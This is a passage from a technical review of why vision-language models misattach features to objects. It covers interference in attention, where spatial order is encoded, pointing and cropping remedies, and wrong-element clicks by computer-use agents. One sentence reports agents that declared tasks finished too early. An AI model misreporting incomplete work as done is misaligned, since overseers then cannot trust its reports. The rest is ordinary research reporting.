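The model first compares a description with the visual tokens, and objects that share features can cause problems at this step. Suppose the text mentions a red square, and a token's fit is 2 if both features match, 1 if one matches and 0 if neither does. Attention weights grow exponentially with fit, so these invented scores give the following weights in two scenes with four objects.

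| Scene | Red square | Other three objects |
|---|---|---|
| All colours and shapes distinct | 71% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 53% | 20%, 20%, 7% |

The retrieved index is a weighted blend of positions. In the second scene, the blend contains less of the right position, and most of the rest comes from the two objects that share a feature with the target. This interference requires objects that share a feature to have overlapping vectors, as they do in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. According to *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), the similarities between the model's vectors correlate at 0.93 with the pattern that reusable features would produce and at 0.63 with the pattern that dedicated codes would produce.

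Assouel and colleagues found weaker position indices in scenes where objects shared features than in scenes with distinct objects, both at the words that describe an object and at the end of the text. To test whether weaker indices cause errors, they took successful trials with distinct objects and averaged the output of the index-selecting heads for each position. They then inserted the average for the correct position into trials with shared features. The table gives accuracy at describing the missing object, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

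| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, index replaced | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Replacing the indices with better ones reduced the errors in every model, which is good evidence that poor indices cause some of them. But the replacement effectively gives the model the missing object's location, and at least half of the gap remains. The inserted average may be too crude, or the heads that fetch features may also be less accurate when neighbouring objects look alike.

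The gap may also overstate the effect of binding. When every object has its own colour and shape, a model can find the missing object without binding, by picking the colour and shape missing from the text. With a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, this shortcut fails because the first three descriptions include both colours and both shapes. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from losing the shortcut, although the weaker indices show that this isn't the only change.

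### Where the spatial order comes from

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vision encoder supplies the information for the position indices or the language model works it out. They studied five open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In the basic task, the model sees three coloured squares in a row or a column and has to name the colour of, for example, the square to the left of the middle one.

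A probe trained on objects' visual tokens identified each object as the left, middle or right one with almost perfect accuracy. When applied to the other tokens, it also gave consistent answers for the empty background, in strips that ran through each object's column. Background tokens therefore contain position information too.

In Gemma 3, the strips appear before the first attention layer, when a background token can't yet contain anything about the squares, so at that stage the probe must be reading the column number that the encoder adds to every token. But the encoder's later layers also represent the order of the objects. When two rows of squares were placed so that the same spot held the right-hand square of one row and the left-hand square of the other, a probe trained on both rows learned to tell the two cases apart.

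To find out which tokens matter for the answer, Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens of the left and right squares with tokens from another image that had the same colours in a different order. Replacing only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole strips containing them did. In most of the models, this worked from the earliest layers of the language model or before them, so the vision encoder's output already contained the order.

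They then removed it by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour alone in the centre of an image, and the background tokens with those of an empty image. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, and Gemma-3-4B's from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 33%. The language model accounted for what remained by rebuilding some of the order in its middle layers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the main source and the language model a backup. Pixtral-12B is an exception because it seems to compute the order in its language model, but it got only 55% of the basic questions right to begin with.

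### Amplifying the signal on photographs

If wrong answers come from a weak order signal, strengthening the signal should correct them. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs with questions such as "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?" They took the directions their probes had learned, multiplied them by a chosen strength, and added them to every visual token. A model had to answer correctly with the two options in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

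| Result | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any change | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Errors corrected, best strength for each image | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| Errors corrected, best single strength | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Errors corrected, strength chosen on other images | 32% to 38% | 22% to 29% |
| Errors corrected by random directions, best strength for each image | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy on all images at one fixed strength | 70.9% | 53.6% |

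The figure of up to 55% is an upper bound, because choosing the best strength for each image requires knowing the right answer. With a strength chosen on other images, the method corrected about a quarter to a third of the errors, though each of these tests had only 21 to 41 errors. The random directions did worse in every comparison, so the gain comes from the order signal.

The last row matters most for practical use, because amplification can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. In Gemma, it corrected about 47 answers and spoiled about 43. In Qwen2-VL-2B, it corrected about 65 and spoiled 17. Larger or newer models have little need for amplification on these photographs. Without it, Qwen2-VL-7B answered 96.1% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98.6%.

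In some of these errors, as in other tests of left and right, the model may have confused the words "left" and "right" rather than swapped the objects. The experiment on photographs doesn't test whether a stronger order signal would stop a model from giving one object another object's colour or label.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Both groups found that the model determines the target's position before it retrieves the target's features. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Cui and colleagues could transfer the position from one run to another in layers 20 to 22, and the colour from layer 23 on. Assouel and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence. Both groups also found that Qwen language models represent an object's position mainly relative to the other objects.

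The two groups disagree about which tokens store an object's place. Assouel and colleagues could swap answers by changing only the objects' tokens, but Cui and colleagues also had to change the background tokens. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. First, Assouel and colleagues changed only the keys, in the layers where the heads that fetch features read them. Cui and colleagues replaced whole vectors, and when they left the background unchanged, it could still supply the original order. Second, one study's questions identified the target by its shape, and the other's by its relation to another object. When Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order signal, changing the objects' tokens alone was enough to swap the answers, so the local indices may be part of what they call the backup.

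The explanations of errors are also compatible. A position index could be poor because the encoder supplied a weak signal, because similar objects interfered with the lookup, or both. Cui and colleagues gave each square a different colour, so their basic task provides little evidence about interference.

If models depend on these strips, dense tables might be harder for them than the same number of scattered objects, though neither group tested this. In these experiments, the background was blank or a picture without competing objects. On a page of invoices, a vertical strip through one Dispute button also runs through every other Dispute button in the column, and a horizontal strip runs through the Pay button in the same row.

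### Information that a model holds but does not use

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as Huang and colleagues warn about their own measure. They trained their probes on 39,200 labelled images to look for particular objects, and a language model may have no attention heads that do the same. The 92% for DINOv2's visual tokens is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a model could get from these tokens than to a prediction of its accuracy.

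LLaVA-1.5 may be an example of the difference. Its vision encoder comes from CLIP. Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors to detect a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, and the classifiers were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. LLaVA-1.5 did very badly on Campbell and colleagues' version of this search. The comparison favours the classifiers, which had only one target to learn, but it suggests that the vision encoder kept the information the search required.

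Changing the vectors gives stronger evidence than reading them. Swapping the indices changes the answer, so the model uses them. Amplifying the order signal corrects some errors, which means the signal was present in those cases but too weak to determine the answer.

A model can fail to use information even after stating it. When Cui and colleagues prompted Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step about the photographs, its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%, although the same instruction raised Qwen2-VL-2B's from 60.0% to 75.2%. Gemma's reasoning often described the scene correctly. In one case, the question was where a bird was relative to a giraffe. The model wrote that the giraffe was clearly above the bird, but then answered "above", assigning the giraffe's position to the bird.

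## Whether looking at one object at a time removes the errors

If similar objects interfere with each other when a model processes them together, processing them one at a time should reduce misbinding. This is hard to test because a model that examines objects one by one usually also writes more text or receives enlarged views, and either could raise its accuracy for reasons unrelated to binding.

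### Similar objects draw attention

The hypothesis assumes that a model's vectors for two objects overlap when the objects share a feature. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* found this overlap in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose vectors fit the pattern for reusable features better than the pattern for dedicated codes. The study showed the model single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, placed each combination at 81 positions, averaged its vectors, and measured how similar the averages were.

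The model's correlation was 0.93 with the pattern for reusable features and 0.63 with the pattern for dedicated codes. The two patterns correlate with each other because, in both, every combination is most similar to itself. If sharing one of two features counts as half similarity, a code made only of reusable features would also score 0.63 on the dedicated-code pattern, so that score doesn't show that the model partly uses dedicated codes. LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 against 0.46) also fitted the reusable-feature pattern better than the dedicated-code pattern.

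The researchers then gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of 50 letters. Each image had one target and roughly equal numbers of distractors that shared its colour, its shape or neither. The model attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. This fits the interference account, but it doesn't prove that attending to those distractors causes wrong answers, because checking green letters and Ts first is a sensible way to find a green T.

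### Training a model to point

Molmo is a family of open models trained to point, which here means writing the coordinates of each object before giving an answer such as a count. This training supervised only the text, not the model's internal attention. Even so, when Molmo-7B writes an object's coordinates, its attention concentrates on that object, then moves to the next. Attention matches the coordinates most closely in layer 19.

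Attention in that layer also helps determine what the model writes. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A few attention heads in layer 19, which the researchers call search heads, produced most of this effect. The researchers found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Preventing a few of these heads from attending to the image greatly reduced accuracy, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads made little difference.

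The swaps also showed how Molmo tracks its progress through a count. Suppose it is counting five cups in order. If the researchers shift its attention from the second cup to the fourth, it continues with the fifth and skips the second and third. If they shift its attention from the fourth cup back to the second, it continues with the fourth instead of recounting the third. Molmo therefore keeps some record of how far it has counted, but one jump ahead can make it miss objects.

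### Search and counting after training

To test whether pointing improves answers, the researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One answered directly, and the other wrote the position, shape and colour of each object before answering. The table shows one of the pointing traces used for training, for a question about whether the image contained a blue H.

| Step | x | y | Shape | Colour |
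|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 83.2 | F | Blue |
| 2 | 5.1 | 27.7 | F | Blue |
| 3 | 8.6 | 46.9 | F | Blue |
| 4 | 8.6 | 93.4 | F | Blue |
| 5 | 9.0 | 70.7 | F | Blue |
| 6 | 9.4 | 58.6 | F | Blue |
| 7 | 16.4 | 20.3 | H | Blue |

The trace moves across the image from left to right and stops at the first blue H, where the answer is "True". The six letters before it are also blue.

For the search task, both versions trained on 2,000 images of 50 letters. Each image had one target or none, and both versions became almost perfect at finding a single target. The researchers then tested them on colour and letter combinations that had not been targets in training, with up to 50 copies of the target in an image. More copies should make the search easier, but only the pointing version coped with them. The direct version had apparently learned some regularity in the training images instead of how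 to search.

For counting, the researchers trained both versions on scenes with 5 to 10 objects and tested them on scenes with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still counted well. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the direct version never had to answer with a number above 10 in training and would score 0% if it had learned to choose only from the numbers it had seen. The pointing version numbers the objects as it goes, so it can repeat the last number as its answer. The search task doesn't have this problem, because the possible answers were "True" and "False" throughout.

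Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. The researchers also trained versions that wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before giving its position. Writing a specific position immediately before the description worked best, including in Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. This order matches the lookup that Assouel and colleagues traced, in which a model first finds an object's position and then retrieves the features stored there. Training to point also shifted Qwen2.5-VL's attention from the distractors to the target.

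The researchers conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their scores don't measure those errors directly. A model can count ten objects correctly while swapping the colours of two of them. Checking each colour in the traces against the object at the stated position would have shown how often this happened.

Results on photographs were also weaker. After training on 21,699 photographs with up to ten objects to count, the pointing version generalised better to larger counts, but both versions struggled even with counts they had seen in training. The traces listed positions without describing the objects, so this experiment doesn't show whether the model attached the right features. The method needs a correct trace for every training image. A program can generate traces for drawn letters, but the researchers doubt that programs could do this for a broad range of tasks.

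### When objects cannot be separated

An earlier experiment suggests that serial processing helps only if the model can single out each object. In *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to count one to eight irregular shapes. The shapes were either separate or heavily overlapping, and either all the same colour or each a different colour.

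Models trained to reason in writing reached 99.7% accuracy when the shapes were separate and had different colours, which let them refer to "the red one" and "the green one" in the text. Written reasoning gave no significant benefit when the shapes overlapped. OpenAI's o3, which could crop the image, counted separate shapes perfectly whether or not their colours differed, but cropping didn't help with overlapping shapes either. People were fairly accurate in all four conditions and took longer over the harder ones.

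Budny and colleagues also found that models tended to be less accurate on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of −0.73 between people's response times and the models' accuracy across 37 geometric concepts. The researchers take long response times as a sign of serial processing, but many other things can make a problem slow for people and hard for models. The results with cropping and written reasoning are better evidence because they show what happens when a model gains a way to work step by step.

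On the page with two invoices, the controls don't overlap, so a crop could isolate any one of them. The two Dispute buttons look identical, but a model can tell them apart in writing as "Dispute in A's row" and "Dispute in B's row". Similar unlabelled icons in a row would be harder to tell apart in text.

### Why long written reasoning is not looking again

Models do most of their looking at the start of their written reasoning, although they can attend to the image at every step and a long answer could in principle include many separate looks. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, measured attention in eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of written tokens, and the models then attended more and more to their own text.

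Part of this decline occurs because attention weights add up to one and, as *Look on Demand* (2026) points out, text accumulates while the number of visual tokens stays the same. If every token matched the query equally well, 256 visual tokens would receive 72% of the attention alongside 100 text tokens, but only 11% alongside 2,000. A model can counteract this dilution by making the relevant visual tokens match the query much better than the rest, but the measurements suggest models do so less and less as the text grows.

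Sammani and Deligiannis tested whether later looks at the image matter by deleting all visual tokens partway through the answers. The table gives Qwen3-VL-32B's percentage accuracy on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

| Test | Image kept | Deleted after 50 written tokens | Deleted after 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics) | 74.31 | 67.64 | 73.62 |
| LogicVista (logic) | 51.56 | 27.90 | 45.98 |

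On WeMath, the model hardly needed the image after the first 200 tokens. On LogicVista, deleting the image late lowered the score by more than five points, so the model was still using it to some extent. In the two other image tests, late deletion made almost no difference, probably in part because many answers had already ended.

These results leave open whether looking again would help, because a model that has copied everything it needs into its text can do without the image. But if it has written that invoice A is due, it will mostly reason from that sentence and may never check it against the screen. Asking the model to check its answer may not be enough. According to *ReGround* (2026), whether a second look helps depends heavily on how well the model identifies what needs checking.

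### Tasks that require repeated looking

The ActiveVision benchmark of July 2026 contains 85 problems that are hard to solve from a single description of the image. They include tracing a path through a maze, following a chain of arrows, counting tangled loops, and finding which of several outlines differs. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, both at their highest effort settings and without tools. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per problem.

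More reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the highest available level increased the cost nearly a hundredfold but raised its score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, a gain of seven problems. On tasks that involve following a path, models usually went wrong at the first or second step.

ActiveVision is strong evidence that written reasoning doesn't give these models the kind of repeated looking that people use, but it is weaker evidence about binding. Someone can trace a maze without deciding which colour belongs to which object, and a model may fail because it can't make out thin lines or subtle differences in shape. ActiveVision therefore shows that these models largely lack the proposed remedy, but not that adding it would remove binding errors.

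Letting the models write and run image-processing code helped a lot, raising Claude Fable 5 to 50.6% and GPT-5.5 to 37.6%, though they needed 12 to 14 minutes per problem. The models often used the code to measure the image rather than look at it, for example by isolating regions by colour and counting them. When the code treated a shadow as part of a path, the models often failed to notice.

Newer models have better vision. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 73.4% without tools on Chartography, a chart-reading test. But reading a chart may take only one or two looks at the right place, so this score is weak evidence of whether the model can trace a maze.

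### Cropping and zooming

Cropping during reasoning, which o3 popularised, lets a model look at part of an image again. The model names a region, a program returns it as a new image, and the model receives new visual tokens for it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, tested this with 300 questions about small details in crowded streets, shelves, documents and maps. The target covered no more than 1% of the image in 99% of the questions.

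To check whether the returned images mattered, they also ran a version in which every crop came back black. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the nine models, and the average number of crops per question when the crops were real.

| Model | No cropping | Black crops | Real crops | Crops per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 | 12.00 | 56.00 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.11 | 13.33 | 48.00 | 3.9 |
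| GPT-5.4 | 14.33 | 8.33 | 31.22 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 8.33 | 7.67 | 11.44 | 1.6 |

A majority vote of three people reached 63%. The best model came fairly close, and its results with black crops show that it relied on the content of the real ones. But making more crops didn't guarantee better results. GPT-5.4 made three times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro and gained less than half as much. Cropping corrected 75 of GPT-5.4's wrong answers but made 20 right ones wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it corrected 129 and made 15 wrong.

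Crops this small both remove distractors and reveal detail, so the gains can't be attributed to fewer binding errors alone. Yao and colleagues' comparison of original and enlarged crops suggests that a good part of the gains comes from the added detail. In *InstaBind-Lite*, where the objects were large and easy to see, cropping helped some models and made others slightly worse.

Newer models also benefit from choosing their own views when they control a robot. *VABench* (2026) compared this with giving them five fixed views. Each model attempted five tasks with one robot arm, 20 times each. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 55 of the 100 attempts with the fixed views and 86 with views it chose. Opus 5 rose from 44 to 77, and Qwen 3.8 Max from 42 to 78. Most of these tasks involve handling a single bottle or cube, so the models probably gained more from judging positions accurately than from telling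 similar objects apart.

On easier image tests, the returned crop may hardly matter. Chen and colleagues found that all nine models still scored 76% to 87% on V* Bench, an older visual search test, when every crop was black. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that requested crops but received only a short note that the image had been skipped. It scored 78.01% on V* Bench, compared with 78.53% for a version trained with real crops, and its average across six tests was slightly higher than that version's.

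Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to the text of the request, which states what to look for and where. This agrees with the pointing experiments, in which writing coordinates helped even though the model received no new image. The two findings about crops are also compatible. Writing down a location may be enough to direct the model's attention when the original visual tokens already contain the answer, but the model needs the enlarged crop when the detail is too small for those tokens to capture, as in *VisualNeedle*.

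The gains in Shao and colleagues' experiment depend on which baseline is used. Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.83% on V* Bench when it had to use the cropping procedure, but 80.63% when it answered directly. Both trained versions did slightly worse than the original model did when answering directly, so much of their improvement may have come from learning to use the procedure.

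Training with real crops also reduced accuracy on V* Bench's questions about relative position, from 71.05% to 57.89%. The subset is small, and Shao and colleagues don't establish the cause, but a crop around one object can cut out the other object in the relation. On the invoice page, a tight crop of B's row would make it easier to match "Dispute" to the right button, but it would also remove invoice A, so the agent could no longer see that B is the one below the paid invoice.

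## Computer-use agents that click the wrong element

Many on-screen controls, like the Dispute buttons, look the same in every row, and their position shows what each one acts on. A model can therefore recognise the button correctly and still click the wrong copy.

### Why screens are hard for binding

On the invoice page, the instruction identifies the right Dispute button only by a status in another column of another row. Each extra invoice adds another button that matches the word "Dispute" equally well.

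*MMBench-GUI* (2025) lists identical buttons, icons with only subtle differences, and greyed-out controls that resemble active ones among the main difficulties in locating elements on a screen. The right control can also depend on which window is open. In a failure from *GUI-AIMA* (2025), a model working in Word ignored the open "Paragraph" window and clicked a button that had the same function but wasn't clickable. Models can also click the wrong element when the label is unique. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) describes models that click the words "First Name" instead of the input field below them.

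An agent can also repeat the same error when a screen has many similar elements. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes an agent that zooms in to search for its target. On screens like the layers panel of a design program, it sometimes kept returning the same wrong coordinates with high confidence.

A single click may require several correct bindings. The invoice task needs four, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right only 81% of the time. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similarly strict standard to image descriptions, scoring a description zero if any essential fact was wrong. Almost all of the 25 models tested did worst on images of user interfaces. The models were describing images rather than clicking, but an agent also needs to get every relevant fact right.

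### Where wrong clicks land

Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 16,164 instructions from five datasets, which gave 161,640 predicted clicks. A separate program, OmniParser-v2, drew a box around each piece of text and each icon it detected. The researchers counted a wrong click inside one of these boxes as an element error and any other wrong click as a background error.

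| Measure | Range across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Share of wrong clicks that hit another element (median model) | 74.3% to 88.8% |
| Share expected if the wrong clicks were spread evenly over the screen | 22.7% to 39.3% |
| Cases with at least two wrong models in which two or more chose the same element | 55.5% to 79.1% |
| Cases with at least five wrong models in which five or more chose the same element | 12.9% to 28.2% |

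Two people checked 100 of the clicks that the program had labelled as this kind of error and agreed with the label for 92. Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed another 500 and classified the annotated target as the only element that fitted the instruction for 94% of them. Most of these errors are therefore real rather than faults in the test.

But an "element" in this analysis does not have to be a working control. A click on the word "Paid" would count, although it would probably do nothing. The figures may therefore overstate how often a wrong click activates something.

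Random clicking is also a weak comparison because even a model with poor aim usually aims at a control, and a click that narrowly misses one toolbar icon often lands on the next. In every combination of model and dataset, the largest group of errors was on elements outside a rectangle three times the target's width and height, but these elements can still be close to the target, as with A's Dispute button. Wrong clicks were also at least 2.7 times as dense near the target as elsewhere, which either poor aim or confusion with neighbouring controls would produce.

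The shared distractors are better evidence that models choose wrong elements for a reason, but the figure for two models has to be compared with chance. If ten models were all wrong and each chose at random among 20 elements, at least two would agree 93% of the time. At least five would agree only about 0.1% of the time, so the observed rate of 12.9% to 28.2% is very unlikely to be coincidence. The cause could be a shared label, a misleading icon or a habit the models learned from similar training data, and only some of these involve misbinding.

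As with misbinding in *InstaBind-Lite*, accuracy doesn't reliably show how often a model clicks the wrong element. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of 1,581 instructions on high-resolution screenshots of professional software, GUI-Libra-8B was more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (54.84% against 49.65%) but clicked wrong elements more often (38.20% against 33.02% of all attempts).

### Training against the distractor

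Grounding models usually learn from examples that give only the correct click. Zhang and colleagues added examples that also show a mistake a model is likely to make. To find these mistakes, they ran GTA1-7B and GUI-Libra-8B on training screenshots and kept the cases where both models chose the same wrong element and Gemini confirmed the error. This gave 4,292 target-distractor pairs, to which they added the same number of ordinary examples.

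Their method, ConClick, gives each region of the screen a score S, based on how strongly the last token of the prompt attends to the visual tokens in that region. Two losses then push the target's score above those of its competitors:

- ranking loss = −log[exp(S of target) / sum of exp(S) over all candidates]
- margin loss = log[1 + exp(0.3 + S of distractor − S of target)]

The candidates are the target, the known distractor and up to three other high-scoring regions. In the invented example below, B's Dispute button is the target and A's is the known distractor.

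| Stage | B's Dispute | A's Dispute | B's Pay | A's Pay | Ranking loss | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| After training | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Training adds these losses, with small weights, to the usual loss for writing the right coordinates. The next table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro, as percentages of all attempts. The last column is the percentage left after the other two.

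| Version | Correct | On another element | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.71 | 33.84 | 11.45 |
| Trained on random examples | 59.90 | 32.64 | 7.46 |
| Trained on the new examples, coordinates only | 62.43 | 32.26 | 5.31 |
| ConClick (new examples and both losses) | 66.03 | 30.30 | 3.67 |
| ConClick with a second look (ReClick) | 72.36 | 25.87 | 1.77 |

ConClick raised accuracy by 11.3 points. Training on random examples alone accounted for 5.2 of those points, the new examples added 2.5, and the two losses added 3.6. Although the method is meant to reduce clicks on the wrong element, most of the total gain came from fewer clicks on the background and fewer failures of other kinds. Part of that gain may reflect a change of prompt, because the original model used its own prompt and coordinate format.

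The method worked more as intended on OSWorld-G, a test with 510 instructions. It raised accuracy from 63.33% to 70.20%, and about three quarters of the gain came from fewer clicks on wrong elements. On MMBench-GUI's grounding test, it raised accuracy from 83.72% to 86.28%.

### A second look at competing regions

ReClick, the second look, compares several possible clicks before choosing one:

1. The model predicts a click from the full screenshot.
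2. A program selects the two highest-scoring of four large, overlapping regions, plus a smaller region around the first click.
3. The program doubles the size of each region, and the model predicts one click in each. This gives four candidates in total.
4. The program scores each candidate by how probable the model finds its coordinates in the other views that contain it, and by how close it is to the other candidates. The candidate with the best combined score becomes the final click.

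The two high-scoring regions each cover 60% of the screen's width and height. A region of that size could keep both invoices in view, unlike a tight crop of B's row.

Without these two regions, accuracy was 66.29%, barely above ConClick alone. Looking at competing regions seems to help more than looking again around the first click, but the scoring rule makes the comparison unfair. With only two candidates, each view usually scores its own click higher, the scores tie, and the program keeps the first click. The second look can therefore rarely change the answer.

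Even with both methods, the model clicked the wrong element in about one attempt in four. These clicks made up 94% of its remaining errors, compared with 75% for the original model.

### How accurately the strongest models click

The models in that analysis are small. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger ones on 1,500 instructions, split equally among spreadsheets, text documents and 100 professional applications. Every screenshot was 1024 by 768 pixels. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last row is for a specialist grounding model with 9 billion parameters.

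| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2 | 25.8 | 73.6 | 54.5 |

Claude Fable 5 made only 12 errors in 500 attempts on spreadsheets, even though a grid of nearly identical cells should be a hard case for binding. Its 78.1% success rate on the thin handles for resizing rows implies that seven of the 12 errors were on those handles, so at most five, or 1% of attempts, can have come from choosing the wrong cell or header. The strongest models evidently connect rows and columns very reliably in clean, moderately sized grids.

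UI-Venus-2-9B found cells and headers 89% to 100% of the time when the instruction named them directly, but succeeded on only 3% of instructions that gave a position relative to another cell. The invoice task requires following the second kind of instruction, because "the invoice below the paid one" identifies a row only by its position relative to another.

The low scores on text have less to do with binding. Claude Fable 5 found the right word 90.2% of the time but put the cursor in the right place, often between two characters, only 64.7% of the time. When it had to draw a box around a passage or field, it succeeded 56.0% of the time. The box had to cover at least 90% of the target, and at least 70% of the box's area had to lie on the target, so a model could identify the right passage and still fail by drawing the box imprecisely.

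In the professional applications, icons made up 38.0% of the targets but 57.3% of the failures across models, so models failed on icons at about twice the rate they failed on other targets. Sacco and colleagues attribute this mainly to difficulty matching an intended action to the right icon. A model could have this problem even with a single icon on the screen, because it comes from not knowing what a symbol means.

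Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded on only 3.1% of the tasks and Qwen3.8 Max on 2.8%, because both mostly wrote coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 instead of in pixels. Converting the coordinates to pixels raised their scores to 78.1% and 55.4%. Without the conversion, an analysis of where their clicks landed would have wrongly counted many of them as choices of the wrong element.

### Errors over a whole task

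An agent makes many clicks in one task, so even a low error rate matters. In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested agents on materials science software, allowing up to 50 steps per task. Among the desktop software runs they inspected from one model, Doubao-seed-1-8, about 30% contained at least one grounding error. The agent recovered in half of these runs.

This model averaged 39 steps per task on desktop software. If an error were equally likely at every step, an error rate of only 0.9% per step would be enough to affect 30% of runs.

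In one run, the agent had to arrange two spectra side by side in Avantage, a program whose toolbars contain many similar icons. It kept missing the layout icon and clicking others that opened new data windows. By step 40 it had opened 19 of these windows, and it ran out of steps without finishing. Each new screenshot showed the effect of the last click, but the agent didn't use this to correct its choice.

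Doubao failed 76% of the desktop tasks. If the inspected runs were typical, grounding errors ended about 15% of all runs, or a fifth of the failures, so more accurate clicking alone would not prevent most failures. Wu and colleagues also found agents that declared a task finished too early, repeated useless actions or lacked knowledge of the software.

### Are wrong-element clicks misbindings?

At least four causes can lead to a wrong-element click.

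| Cause | Example on the invoice page | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Right label in the wrong row | The model clicks A's Dispute button because it assigns that button to B | The error disappears when each button has a unique label |
| Wrong reading of an icon | The buttons are icons, and the model takes the Pay icon for Dispute | The model also misnames the icon when it appears alone |
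| Wrong plan | The model decides to pay invoice B before disputing it | The model states a wrong next step |
| Right target with wrong coordinates | The model intends B's Dispute button but clicks 60 pixels too high, on A's | The error remains when an outline marks the target |

An agent may click the wrong element because it confuses two copies of a control, misreads a control, aims poorly or follows a wrong plan. Only the first is a misbinding. Each instruction in the data from Zhang and colleagues asks for a single click, which largely rules out wrong plans, but the data don't separate the other three causes. Counting how often the clicked element has the same text or icon as the target would help. A high share would point to confusion between copies, while a low share would point to misread controls or poor aim.

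*PointerBench* varies the type of target and shows that the strongest models have more trouble with icons and exact positions than with cells in a grid. It doesn't show what the models clicked when they missed.

Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, used an AI judge to distinguish wrong plans from wrong coordinates by examining the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The judge recorded a grounding error only if the agent intended the right target but missed it. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the judge found grounding errors in 27.5% of cases on OSWorld (desktop tasks) and 70.0% on WebForge (web tasks). On OSWorld, it also found a misunderstanding of the task or plan in 82.6% of cases and a misreading of the screen in 73.1%. A run could receive several labels, so these categories of failure overlap.

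This scheme has no separate category for misbinding. In one example, the agent misreads a cell and enters a formula under "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned". The agent may have attached the wrong heading to the column, which would be a misbinding, or it may have misread the words. The large difference between the two tests shows that the mix of causes depends heavily on the software, so no single figure for the share of misbindings would apply to all agents.

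### The closest existing test

*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) comes closest to testing misbinding directly. It uses 497 pairs of instructions, and both instructions in a pair share a screenshot and a reference element. One might specify the button to the left of that element and the other the button to its right. A model that misreads the relation should click the other instruction's target.

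The 19 models rarely clicked the wrong one of the two candidate elements, but 60% to 92% of clicks missed both. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate, at 31.3%. Clicks that hit a candidate hit the right one about 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, and nearest and farthest. For "inside" and "outside" a panel, the figure was 55%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The figure was the same for visible and hidden elements. Containment matters when the right button depends on the window it is in, but the tests of containment used only artificial screens.

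Swapped relations thus explain few of these errors, but the many clicks outside both candidates are hard to interpret. A model may have chosen the wrong reference element, which could be a misbinding, or it may have missed the element it was aiming for. On the real screenshots in *GUI-Primitives*, every model's accuracy was close to zero, including that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which succeeded on 78.8% of *PointerBench*'s tasks in professional applications. The instructions in *GUI-Primitives* are harder and many targets in these screenshots are tiny, but such a large gap suggests that image size or coordinate conversion also contributed.

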